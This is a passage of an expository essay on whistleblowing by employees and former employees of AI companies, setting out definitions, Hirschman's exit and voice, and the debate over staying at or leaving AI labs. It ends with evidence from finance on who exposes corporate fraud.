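# Insider whistleblowing and the influence of former employees on AI industry accountability

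## What counts as whistleblowing and what influence means

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation by someone who works there or once did. Most of what researchers know about it comes from older industries such as banking, medicine and nuclear power. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In recent years several of their employees have resigned or spoken out over safety, and some have acted in ways that only partly count as whistleblowing.

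Insiders matter because companies control who knows what, dividing knowledge among ranks, departments and teams. *Citizen duty or Stasi society?*, an essay on whistleblowing in organisations and communities, describes the whistleblower as someone who disrupts that division by taking knowledge to a person outside it. A regulator with the power to demand documents may still not know which ones to ask for. This gap in knowledge is wide in AI. The law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), points to an imbalance of information between the industries that design AI and the public. Many algorithms are proprietary, and courts have refused defendants access to the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

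An insider has the facts but depends for a salary on the company those facts would embarrass. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli reasoned that nearly every employee needs the money and standing a job provides, so they expected more whistleblowing where people believe they could find acceptable work elsewhere.

### Who speaks, about what, and to whom

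In the same paper, Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to any person or body that "may be able to effect action". Most later research has used this definition, and *The Sound of Silence*, a Canadian government review, calls it perhaps the most frequently used. The political scientist Rodney Smith, cited in the textbook *Global Corruption*, adopts it because it matches how governments and other scholars use the word and because it leaves many claims about whistleblowers open to testing.

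The speaker must be a current or former member of the organisation. Near and Miceli count anyone whose actions the organisation controls as a member, which includes contractors. People can qualify whether they speak before or after leaving. Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell used the definition in *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies* to study people who had spoken up while in their jobs and had then resigned, changed posts or lost their jobs as a result. The speaker must also lack the authority to stop the practice. A junior tester who reports a dangerous product needs someone more powerful to act, whereas a chief executive who cancels it is managing the company. Auditors whose job obliges them to report wrongdoing still qualify.

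"Illegitimate" is harder to define than "illegal". Near and Miceli take the term from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation's authority to do something depends on its members and society accepting that it may. For example, firms commonly made their employees buy the firm's products, but the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped putting up with it. Near and Miceli add that illegitimacy depends on who is judging, so a whistleblower can be sincere and wrong. However, an employee who merely suggests improvements to proper decisions that he or she dislikes is expressing some other form of dissent. The definition is also limited to practices "under the control of their employers". This matters for AI because an employee who objects to competition among all the developers is complaining partly about something that no single employer controls.

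Scholars disagree most about who must receive a report for it to count as whistleblowing. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for defining it narrowly as a dissenting act of public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation. A definition quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* likewise requires the information to go outside the normal channels, as a moral protest. Near and Miceli also count internal reports, because researchers must study both internal and external reports to learn how they differ. They were less sure whether a report to one's immediate supervisor should count, and left that question to be settled by evidence.

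The evidence since then favours the wide version. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, as did over 80% of the last reports. In the survey by Kenny and colleagues, 90% of 92 respondents had tried to raise their concerns more than twice. A definition that began at the first outside report would omit the earlier part of many of these cases, and would exclude every case in which a manager listened and fixed the problem. It would also give a misleading picture of whistleblowers' loyalties. Near and Miceli cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal employees, and went outside only after managers had rebuffed and punished them.

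### Leaks, resignations, warnings and testimony

Leaking means passing on confidential material without permission, whether it reveals a crime or only next year's product. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists secret documents on American surveillance, was both a leaker and a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition. *Those who listen*, a study of the outsiders who receive disclosures, introduces him under that definition. An employee who reports a fraud to a regulator through its official channel blows the whistle without leaking.

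Internal dissent covers any objection an employee raises with colleagues or managers, including objections to lawful but unwise decisions. Martin and Rifkin observe in *The dynamics of employee dissent* that some writers stretch "whistleblowing" to cover all of it, while others reserve the word for open disclosure of significant wrongdoing. An engineer who tells the safety department that a manager forged a test result is both dissenting internally and whistleblowing.

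Resignation in protest is different from whistleblowing. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, exit (leaving it) and voice (trying to change it by speaking), and Near and Miceli classify whistleblowing as voice. Someone who resigns without ever explaining why has disclosed nothing. If they publish their reasons, they have used both exit and voice, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which had the effect.

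A public warning is an insider's statement that something is dangerous. It need not allege that anyone broke a rule, but news reports often call it whistleblowing. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, applies the word to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic. Coxon said in the interview that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Insiders can also give a warning without resigning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right.

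The line between whistleblowing and warning about a technology is blurry because Near and Miceli's list includes "immoral" practices. Someone who thinks building a technology at all is reckless is, in a sense, accusing the employer of an immoral practice. But an investigator can check whether a company falsified a test more easily than whether a forecast is right, so allegations and forecasts are worth separating even when one person makes both.

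Expert testimony is an opinion based on training and experience, given to a court, regulator or legislature. The witness may never have worked for the company in question and doesn't have to reveal anything secret. Testifying as an expert can let a former insider keep speaking long after their inside information is out of date.

### Four hard cases

Harry Markopolos, the outside analyst who warned American regulators about the financier Bernard Madoff, appears on lists of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker record him as one of only two certain outsiders in their sample, along with the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich. As an outsider, he is not a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition. The distinction matters because an outside analyst has no job at the firm to lose and owes it no secrecy, but can work only from what the firm lets outsiders see. His case is therefore good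 evidence of how regulators treat warnings, but not of what insiders can achieve.

Suppose an engineer resigns over a lawful heater that meets every standard but still burns children more often than she can accept. If she leaves quietly, that is exit. If she tells a safety agency that managers know the burn rate and sell the heater anyway, that is whistleblowing even though no one broke a law, because she has told a body that may be able to act about a practice that her employer controls and she considers immoral. If she says only that a different casing would be better, that is a design suggestion. The engineers who left General Electric in 1976 over the safety of nuclear reactors were close to the boundary between whistleblowing and a design suggestion.

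An insider who anonymously tells a journalist about wrongdoing counts as a whistleblower. Near and Miceli say so explicitly and give the example of Deep Throat, the unnamed official who helped reporters uncover the Watergate scandal. A journalist cannot order a company to stop anything, but publicity can prompt people with that power to act. In *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (2008), William De Maria of the University of Queensland instead defines a whistleblower as someone who discloses openly, acts wholly or mainly in the public interest, and suffers as a result. Because this definition excludes anyone who does not suffer, it cannot be used to measure how often whistleblowers escape punishment.

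Beri and Baker found that only 13% of the whistleblowers they studied sought anonymity. They attribute the low figure to their sampling, because people who remain anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

Staff who sign an open letter are the hardest of the four cases to classify. De Maria treats whistleblowing as individual and protest as collective, each with internal and external forms, but argues that people move between them: "Monday's whistleblower may be Tuesday's petitioner". He concedes that this picture is somewhat overstated and rests more on anecdote than on research. Near and Miceli's definition does not require anyone to act alone, so whether the signers are whistleblowers depends on what the letter says. If forty employees write that their company skipped a safety test it had promised, all forty are whistleblowers. If they instead ask the government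 for stricter rules, they are issuing a public warning, protesting, or both. Many letters could mix the two, so each claim has to be assessed separately. A joint letter probably carries more weight but gives less detail, because a text that forty people can sign seldom includes something that only one of them saw.

### Influence as a difference made

Influence is a change in what a company, regulator, court, legislature or the public does that would not have happened, or not so soon, without the insider. Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, focused on whether the whistleblower succeeded in getting the wrongdoing stopped. Influence is broader because it includes a new law or an investigation even when the original practice continues, but stricter because it excludes the end of a practice that the company was about to stop anyway.

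That condition is hard to check. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, described how the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target their owners with political advertisements. Katyal writes that Wylie's account triggered a series of federal inquiries. This is plausible, because he gave an inside account of a scheme he said he had helped to invent, but the fact that the inquiries followed his account would not alone prove that it caused them.

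The case for influence is weaker when the person who acts already favored similar action. After Coxon's posts, which reached more than 100 million people overnight, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, also notes that Sanders had called for AI regulation before. Sanders used the warning as a new argument, but his announcement does not show whether the Senate would have seen such a bill without it.

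Collections of famous cases don't show how often whistleblowing succeeds. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their collection includes only successful reports, because failed ones rarely become public.

Insiders can influence six groups. The company can stop the practice. Near and Miceli separate that decision from whether the company punishes the person who reported it, so firing the whistleblower does not mean the report failed. Regulators can investigate and impose penalties. Courts can award damages and force companies to hand over documents, and legislators can change the rules for everyone. Public opinion affects customers, voters and potential recruits. Colleagues can confirm an account or come forward with their own, and they notice what happens to the person who spoke first.

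Insiders seem to care a great deal about whether reporting will make a difference. In a 1981 survey of American federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% named effectiveness as one of the two things that would matter most in deciding whether to report wrongdoing. About 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggest that effectiveness comes first, because someone who expects a report to change nothing has no reason to go on to consider the risk of punishment.

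### Information, credibility, access and freedom to speak

Paul van Buitenen was an auditor at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. In December 1998, after the Commission's official reporting channels had disappointed him, he sent a 34-page letter and about 600 pages of documents to Magda Aelvoet, who led the Greens in the European Parliament. De Maria describes this as an alliance between a whistleblower and a protest movement.

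Van Buitenen had information that the recipient lacked, in a form that others could check. He had credibility because financial control was his profession. Near and Miceli expected organisations to yield more often to credible and powerful members, but an early test, which used crude measures of how far the organisation depended on the person, gave mixed results. Van Buitenen gained access to decision-makers through Aelvoet. He also had, or took, the freedom to speak, which depends on the law, a person's contracts and their finances. Wylie had less formal freedom, since he risked being sued under the nondisclosure agreements he had signed.

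If any one of these four factors is missing, the others can have little effect. An employee who has proof of fraud but dares not breach her contract may change nothing. Good documents can make up for some missing credibility, but even the best documents have no effect if nobody discloses them.

Leaving a job changes all four, but not all in the same direction. In a hypothetical case, Marta, a test engineer at an AI developer, learns in March that managers have cut a safety test from four weeks to one, and she resigns in June.

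A former employee's information starts to age as soon as she leaves. She knows precisely what happened in March, but by December the company has released another model and rewritten its tests, and she cannot say whether the new tests are any better. She becomes more credible to a legislator's staff because the company no longer pays her, although it may call her disgruntled, as it might have done had she stayed. She can no longer talk informally with the head of testing at work, but she can spend a morning with a committee that she would never have dared to call while she worked there.

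Her freedom to speak depends on what she signs when she leaves. The company can no longer dismiss her, but she is still bound by the confidentiality agreement from her first day. Her severance pay comes with a non-disparagement agreement, which bars her from criticising the company, even by citing public facts. If she signs it, she may be less free to speak than she was as an employee.

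## Whether an insider has more influence by staying or by leaving

Marta, the test engineer in the example above, could also have kept her job and continued to object. Most writers on this choice start from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about how leaving and complaining can strengthen or undermine each other.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman began with the customers of a firm whose product has got worse. Managers can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but they learn what it is from complaints. He then extended the idea to party members, citizens and employees.

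The possibility of exit makes voice stronger. Managers have a reason to listen to a critic when they know she could leave and they would miss her. Hirschman thought this works even when nobody threatens to leave, provided everyone understands that they could. But if leaving is very easy, people may not bother to complain. Voice therefore works best where members can leave but are reluctant to. Loyalty, his word for attachment to an organisation, makes them reluctant. Loyal members stay longer than they otherwise would and use the time to press for change.

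When people leave, the organisation loses their voice, and the first to go are often those who care most about quality. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the lost revenue did not alarm managers much because the state covered the railways' losses. Managers in that position may be glad to see critics go. The *Washington Monthly* quotes his remark that the people who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to give an exit to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable". An AI company with many applicants for each post might also not mind losing a few critics, as long as it can replace their skills.

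Resigning in protest is a special case of leaving because the person who resigns often cannot escape the harm. A customer can avoid a bad toaster by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman wrote that the real choice for such a person is between voice from within and voice from without. He regretted that American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War so seldom resigned and said why. Instead, President Johnson's administration gave them a recognised role as in-house dissenters. This eased their consciences and let their colleagues feel they had heard the other side, but everyone discounted the objections because they knew them in advance. Hirschman also noticed that the worse an organisation's conduct becomes, the more a member may feel obliged to stay and prevent something worse still, and by that reasoning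 there is never a right time to leave.

Hirschman originally treated exit as very easy and voice as difficult. He later revised this, after the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University reminded him that people can value protesting for its own sake. He also discussed cases in which something other than loyalty makes exit hard. An engineer who will forfeit shares if she leaves this year is an example.

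### What makes a report effective

The threat of exit works only on an organisation that needs the person. Near and Miceli included a similar idea in their 1995 theory of effective whistleblowing, which draws on research about power. According to Al-Thani and Wright's summary of that research in *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (2026), a whistleblower tries to persuade the dominant coalition, the group that controls the organisation, to act against some of its own members. The coalition can correct the wrongdoing or refuse to. It can also retaliate to restore the balance of power it prefers.

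Near and Miceli expected the outcome to depend on the credibility and power of the whistleblower, the accused and whoever receives the report. It also depends on the evidence, how the organisation works, and how much it needs the wrongdoing. A bank will readily stop a clerk from stealing, because it gains nothing from the theft, but equally good evidence may not persuade it to stop selling unsuitable loans if they bring in most of its profit. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process. A study of UK whistleblower journeys*, point out that, under the theory, a powerful recipient helps only if he or she supports the whistleblower.

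On this theory, when Marta resigns she loses whatever power she had because her employer needed her, but she may find it easier to reach a regulator or legislator the company depends on. She loses much more power if she is the only person who understands the testing software than if the company can replace her in a week.

Van Scotter (2005), in *What difference can one person make?*, tested the dependence part of the theory with survey data. The organisation's dependence on the whistleblower and its dependence on the wrongdoing both predicted whether whistleblowing was effective, while the whistleblower's demographic characteristics did not. However, Skivenes and Trygstad found little support in the Norwegian public sector for a model based on the whistleblower's power, according to Vandekerckhove and Phillips's review of earlier work.

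Studies also disagree on whether external reports are more effective than internal ones. The same review covers three field studies of American federal employees and North American auditors, in which Miceli and Near found no significant difference. Dworkin and Baucus found that external reports more often led to investigations and remedies, but they studied 33 legal cases brought by employees who had lost their jobs. That sample leaves out cases in which a manager listened to an internal report and fixed the problem.

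Vandekerckhove and Phillips analysed notes on 868 people who had raised a concern and called a British advice line. At the first attempt, 16.1% believed they had triggered a serious investigation, and at the second, 24.7% did. Regulators did better than most other recipients, and better still when the caller had already tried someone else. These figures record what callers believed, and people whose first report solved the problem had no reason to call. The true success rate is therefore probably higher, and the comparison between recipients is more useful than the percentages themselves.

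Insiders can also make a company act. Near, Dworkin and Miceli (1993) found in *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process* that state whistleblowing laws did not seem to make organisations respond better, whereas procedures the organisations designed themselves had more positive effects. But companies that want to hear bad news may simply be more likely to write good procedures. Either way, the value of staying depends heavily on the employer.

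None of these studies compared people who stayed with similar people who resigned, so the arguments for staying and for leaving must each rest on their own premises.

### The case for staying

The argument for staying is that an insider learns of decisions while managers can still reverse them, that colleagues trust her more than they would an outsider, and that she can create written records for others to use.

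Early knowledge is the strongest of these advantages. Marta heard about the shorter test in March, before the product went out, whereas a former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly. However, employees don't always learn about the things that matter. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post from around the start of 2024, argued against taking safety jobs at the leading AI developers. One commenter who disagreed with Ellen pointed out that safety staff may not know about all the work their company is doing to make its models more capable. The engineers doing that work see more of it. The advantage of early knowledge therefore depends on the job, and an insider who learns of a decision early still needs somebody with the authority to change it.

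Trust among colleagues affects whether people speak. In three studies, including a survey of employees at a multinational company, David Mayer of the University of Michigan and his co-authors found that supervisors and co-workers play a critical part in an employee's decision to report wrongdoing, according to the university's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*. According to *The Psychologist*, which draws on a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, co-workers who dismiss a concern can discourage a colleague from reporting it. A respected insider could thus make it easier for others to speak, but a hostile team could just as well silence her.

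An insider's colleagues may not believe her warnings. The commenter on Ellen's post thought it was easy to dismiss an "AI safety person" who talks about catastrophe, because worrying is that person's job, and harder to dismiss a worried engineer. Hirschman described the same problem in Johnson's administration.

A paper trail consists of dated records, such as memos and emails, that show what managers knew and when. Suppose Marta writes to the head of testing that one week is too short to detect a certain fault. If the fault later hurts someone, an investigator can ask for the email, and the company can't easily claim that nobody foresaw it. The British advice-line data give this some support, because regulators seemed less likely to ignore a concern that the caller had already raised elsewhere, though people who persist may also have better cases. The value of a paper trail is a reason to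 object in writing, but it does little to settle how long Marta should stay afterwards, since she only needs to send the email before she leaves.

### The case for leaving

The argument for leaving is that employment limits what people say, that employees gradually adopt their employer's outlook, and that giving up pay shows sincerity.

There is good evidence that insiders hold back from speaking out. *The Sound of Silence* describes focus groups in which Canadian public servants who had kept quiet about wrongdoing most often cited fear of retaliation and a sense that speaking was futile. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, describes a wider set of pressures around AI companies. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argues that people keep quiet because of secrecy agreements, because they want an AI company to hire them one day,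 or because they defer to friends who work at one. The last two pressures also affect people who have never worked at an AI company. They can continue after someone leaves, since leaving does not end a friendship and may not end the hope of another job in the industry.

It is harder to prove that people adapt to their employer's view, because those who take the job may have agreed with the company already. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave students the file on a real lawsuit over a road accident and assigned each of them the role of the injured plaintiff or the defendant. They paid the students for accurately guessing the judge's award. Plaintiffs guessed much higher than defendants, but the gap was less than half as large when students learned their side only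 after reading the file. Having a side seems to change how people read evidence, even when they are paid to be accurate. Employees are far more attached to their careers than the students were to their assigned sides, although employees also get years of contrary evidence. Resigning does not remove the bias if the next employer is a campaign group with its own outlook.

The claim about sincerity rests on the economics of signalling. An action shows that someone holds a belief if a person without the belief would lose too much by taking it. Let *w* be the value of the job Marta gives up, *b* the value of whatever she gets instead, and *v* the value she places on being free to warn people. If she is sincere, she resigns when *b* + *v* is greater than *w*. Someone who doesn't care about the danger has a *v* of zero, and resigns only when *b* is greater than *w*. So her resignation distinguishes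 her from such a person only when *w* lies between *b* and *b* + *v*.

Suppose Marta earns $400,000 a year. If she moves to a rival that pays $380,000, a mild grievance could explain the move, because she only has to value the change at more than $20,000 a year. If she goes to a charity that pays $80,000, she must value the change at more than $320,000 a year. Audiences rarely know these figures, but they can usually find out where someone went next.

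Experiments support the idea that listeners find people more credible when they argue against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had students read statements about how much power the courts should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger courts, but ineffective when he argued for weaker ones.

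*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) examined why speakers are more persuasive when they argue against the position people expect them to take. The study led readers to expect a speaker to side with business because of his background or his audience. When he argued for protecting the environment instead, readers judged him less biased and changed their opinions more. Berinsky (2017) found the same effect in politics. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* tested corrections of the false rumour that President Obama's health law would set up "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law, worked especially well.

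These findings support the case for leaving less than one might expect. An employee who criticises her company speaks against her own interest, because she risks her salary each time. A former employee no longer has that salary to lose. If she now works for an organisation that campaigns against AI companies, her warnings serve her present employer, and a sceptical listener may discount them. On the other hand, an employee who calls her company's product dangerously powerful can sound as if she is advertising it, and people may ask why she still works there. She can answer that question by resigning. The experiments also measured the opinions of students and survey respondents who had little other information. A regulator who can read the test results should care less about who provided them.

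### The dispute over working at AI companies

AI safety researchers have debated insiders' influence mostly by asking whether to join an AI company at all. Much of this debate took place on forums linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many members had joined AI companies hoping to make them safer.

Elmore thinks it was once reasonable to hope that insiders could influence AI companies. In 2016 she favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, when the company was small enough for them to affect its culture. She changed her mind after the release of ChatGPT, when the product had become extremely valuable and companies were plainly racing each other. She argues that one person who joins a company of a thousand, with duties to investors, will not steer it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".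 Ellen adds that managers can reassign safety researchers to commercial work, and that visible safety teams help companies recruit idealistic staff and lobby politicians.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to Elmore, called her advice overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. He had not seen the corruption she described as inevitable. In his view, people who want jobs in AI policy face more pressure to keep quiet, and her argument shows at most that some people should keep their distance from the companies. He also thought that working at an AI company, or having worked at one, gives people expertise that outsiders can recognise. He cited a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security, which he believed would have influenced public debate much less had it come from an unaffiliated group. Another participant, calebp, listed further benefits of working at the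 companies, including influencing colleagues and having more safety-conscious people in a position to blow the whistle to governments.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours took a similar position in reply to Ellen. A staff member who signed as Benjamin wrote that for some readers the best career step could be a job at a leading AI developer, even in a role outside safety. Ellen objected that the charity's job board sent people straight to the vacancies, without the warnings in its longer article.

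Much of the disagreement is about who would take the job instead. The commenter on Ellen's post argued that if a safety-minded person declines a job, someone less concerned will take it, and the beliefs of the whole organisation will shift a little. When a forum member called Jason raised this with Elmore, she answered that a mass departure would change almost nothing at the companies, because they follow their own agenda whoever holds the jobs. She expected it instead to free the safety movement to speak clearly and press for regulation.

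If Elmore is right that these employees have so little effect, the companies lose nothing when they leave, and by Hirschman's logic their threat to leave gives them no leverage. Another participant was surprised that companies would pay such high salaries to people who weren't helping. Will Aldred replied that the staff might be helping to build profitable products without making the company any more cautious. That distinction seems right, and it matters for bargaining because a company that needs someone's commercial work has a reason to listen to her about safety, even if it would not have hired her for her opinions.

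Neither side offered data on what employees had changed. Elmore relied mainly on how OpenAI had treated its safety teams, and Cotton-Barratt on his impression of the people he knew. The right answer may also differ between employees, since a senior engineer with a say over releases is in a very different position from a new recruit on a small research team.

### Speaking while employed, organising and setting conditions

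An insider can criticise the industry in public and keep the job, as Evan Hubinger did when he backed Jacob Coxon's warning. Such an insider keeps their access, and their criticism should be especially credible, given the evidence about speakers who argue against their own interest. But the company decides who may give interviews on its behalf. A researcher who wants to keep that permission has a reason to soften what she says, and listeners cannot tell how much she left out. She has less reason to soften a memo to colleagues, but the memo does not inform the public.

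Employees have more bargaining power when they act together, because a company can replace one engineer but may be unable to replace half of a department. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman returned within days, and most of the board was replaced. Investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same result, so the outcome can't be credited to the letter alone, but few cases come closer to Hirschman's threat of exit. However, the staff were defending their chief executive and had a ready offer of other jobs. A group that wanted to delay a profitable product would be asking the company to give up something it depends on much more.

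An insider can also stay until a chosen condition is met. Jason suggested that people who join AI companies publicly name "yellow lines", at which they would seriously reconsider staying, and "red lines", at which they would leave. He also suggested living well below the salary and keeping enough friends outside the company, so that neither money nor friendships would make it hard to leave. Committing to such lines directly addresses the trap Hirschman described, in which every deterioration becomes a new reason to stay.

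The wording of Marta's condition for leaving matters, because a vague one such as "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" lets her redefine recklessness a little each year. A friend could check a specific one, such as "I will leave if we release a model without the four-week test." If she keeps the condition to herself, it guards only against her own standards slipping. Telling her managers also makes it a threat. If they need her, that gives them a reason to keep the test, but otherwise they have a reason to stop telling her about the tests.

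## Evidence from finance: how often insiders expose wrongdoing

Frauds at listed companies leave evidence in share prices, lawsuits and news reports, which economists can use to work out who exposed each one. This makes finance better than most fields for counting how often insiders expose fraud, instead of just collecting famous cases.

### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

The best-known count comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that no single watchdog catches most fraud, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators matter more than theories of corporate governance had assumed. The shares given here come from the September 2009 draft and differ a little from those in other drafts.

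The three economists began with 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, so a large fraud is unlikely to escape the list, but many of the suits are weak. To remove the weak ones, the economists kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Two further filters left 216 cases. Legally these are still alleged frauds, because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

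They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first set the exposure in motion. A law student and at least one author coded each case separately, and the authors recoded every case a year later. Their findings sometimes contradicted the popular account. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting came first. As a check, they looked at share prices around their chosen dates and found that they fell by an average of about 20% over two days.

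In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The second column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a price fall) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
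| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed the most cases, narrowly ahead of the next group and well ahead of the SEC, the federal agency that polices the securities markets. But their 17.1% share is only 26 of 152 cases, and those 26 make up 12% of all 216 alleged frauds.

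The count probably understates employees' role in exposing fraud. If an employee secretly tipped off a reporter and the article mentioned no source, the researchers credited the newspaper. They also gave no credit to people like Watkins, who supplied details once a scandal was already breaking, although such details may decide whether anyone is punished. And they could not count frauds that a company stopped early because someone inside complained.

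These figures don't measure how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to expose it. Dyck and colleagues note that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If ten people knew at each of the 152 companies, and one person acted in each of the 26 employee cases, then fewer than 2% of those who knew were the first to expose the fraud. The ten is invented, but with any realistic number, nearly all insiders keep quiet, even though insiders expose a good share of the frauds that come out.

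### Why employees act when they have so little to gain

The authors found it easier to explain why employees stay silent about fraud than why some expose it. Employees who expose a fraud own little of the company and have no duty to police it. More than a third of the whistleblowing employees in the sample hid their identity, and 82% of those who were named lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties sharply changed. Journalists who broke a fraud story, by contrast, had better careers afterwards than colleagues in similar jobs.

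Employees expose fraud partly because they can come across it in their ordinary work, whereas a short seller may spend months on a company's accounts to learn what a bookkeeper already sees. Dyck and colleagues estimated that lacking direct access to inside information made a given type of person 15 percentage points less likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. The effect disappeared when they weighted cases by size, perhaps because a very large fraud justifies the effort of investigating from outside. These estimates compare only ten types of people, so they rest on less independent evidence than the number of cases suggests.

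Some employees also had private reasons. About a third of those named may have wanted to avoid liability for the fraud, and 29% sued for wrongful dismissal. The study could not establish whether the employees who sued were fired for complaining or complained because they were fired.

Money was a strong motive for insiders when it was available, but it seldom was. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to profit from what he knew by betting against its shares, but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then approached a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government, and got only one small consulting contract.

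Employees in health care had a better option because much of that industry's revenue comes from the government. Anyone who knows that a company has cheated the government can file a qui tam suit, a lawsuit on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. If the suit succeeds, the person who filed it receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Three such suits in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

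Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the authors tested other explanations. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to speak up. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowing, but the health care gap remained after the authors controlled for this. The prospect of money also didn't seem to attract false claims, since weak lawsuits made up a smaller share of the total in health care than elsewhere. This is good evidence that rewards work, although it comes from a single industry.

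Legal protection had less visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened employees' protection against dismissal and required listed companies to set up a channel for anonymous complaints. Afterwards, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. This doesn't show that the law discouraged employees, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which lowered the shares of other groups. The authors had only about two years of data after the law, and they suggested that protecting employees' current jobs does little for those whose colleagues shun them or whose company goes bankrupt.

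### What disclosure does to a company

For *Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (2010), Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal gathered allegations of financial wrongdoing that employees had made to the US labour department or that had appeared in the press. Over the five days around the news, the accused companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market. The fall was larger when managers were accused of manipulating reported profits. The accused companies were also more likely than similar ones to correct their accounts later and to face shareholder lawsuits.

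The 2.8% is far smaller than the 20% in the other study, mainly because the researchers chose their cases differently. Dyck and colleagues started from lawsuits, which lawyers file after large price falls, while Bowen, Call and Rajgopal started from the allegations, including many that led nowhere. This makes the 2.8% the better guide to the effect of a typical allegation.

A fall in the share price after a whistleblower's allegation still does not show that the whistleblower caused the loss. Investors were reacting to news of possible fraud, and they might have reacted the same way if an auditor had announced it a month later. Other bad news may have come out in the same week, and employees are probably more inclined to complain at companies already in trouble. The fall is also a poor measure of influence, since the managers can carry on as before.

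*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched government records of employee complaints to enforcement cases over false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

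The obvious explanation is that an insider can tell investigators which documents matter, but the size of the fraud could also explain the link between whistleblowers and larger fines. A fraud of $500 million involves more staff than a fraud of $5 million, so someone is more likely to talk, and it attracts a bigger fine whether anyone talks or not. The analysis controlled for measurable differences in severity, but it could not account for everything an employee knows about how bad a fraud is. Employees may also be more willing to come forward when the evidence is already strong. To settle the matter, researchers would need whistleblowers to come forward in some cases and not others for reasons unrelated to the fraud.

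### How the SEC pays for information

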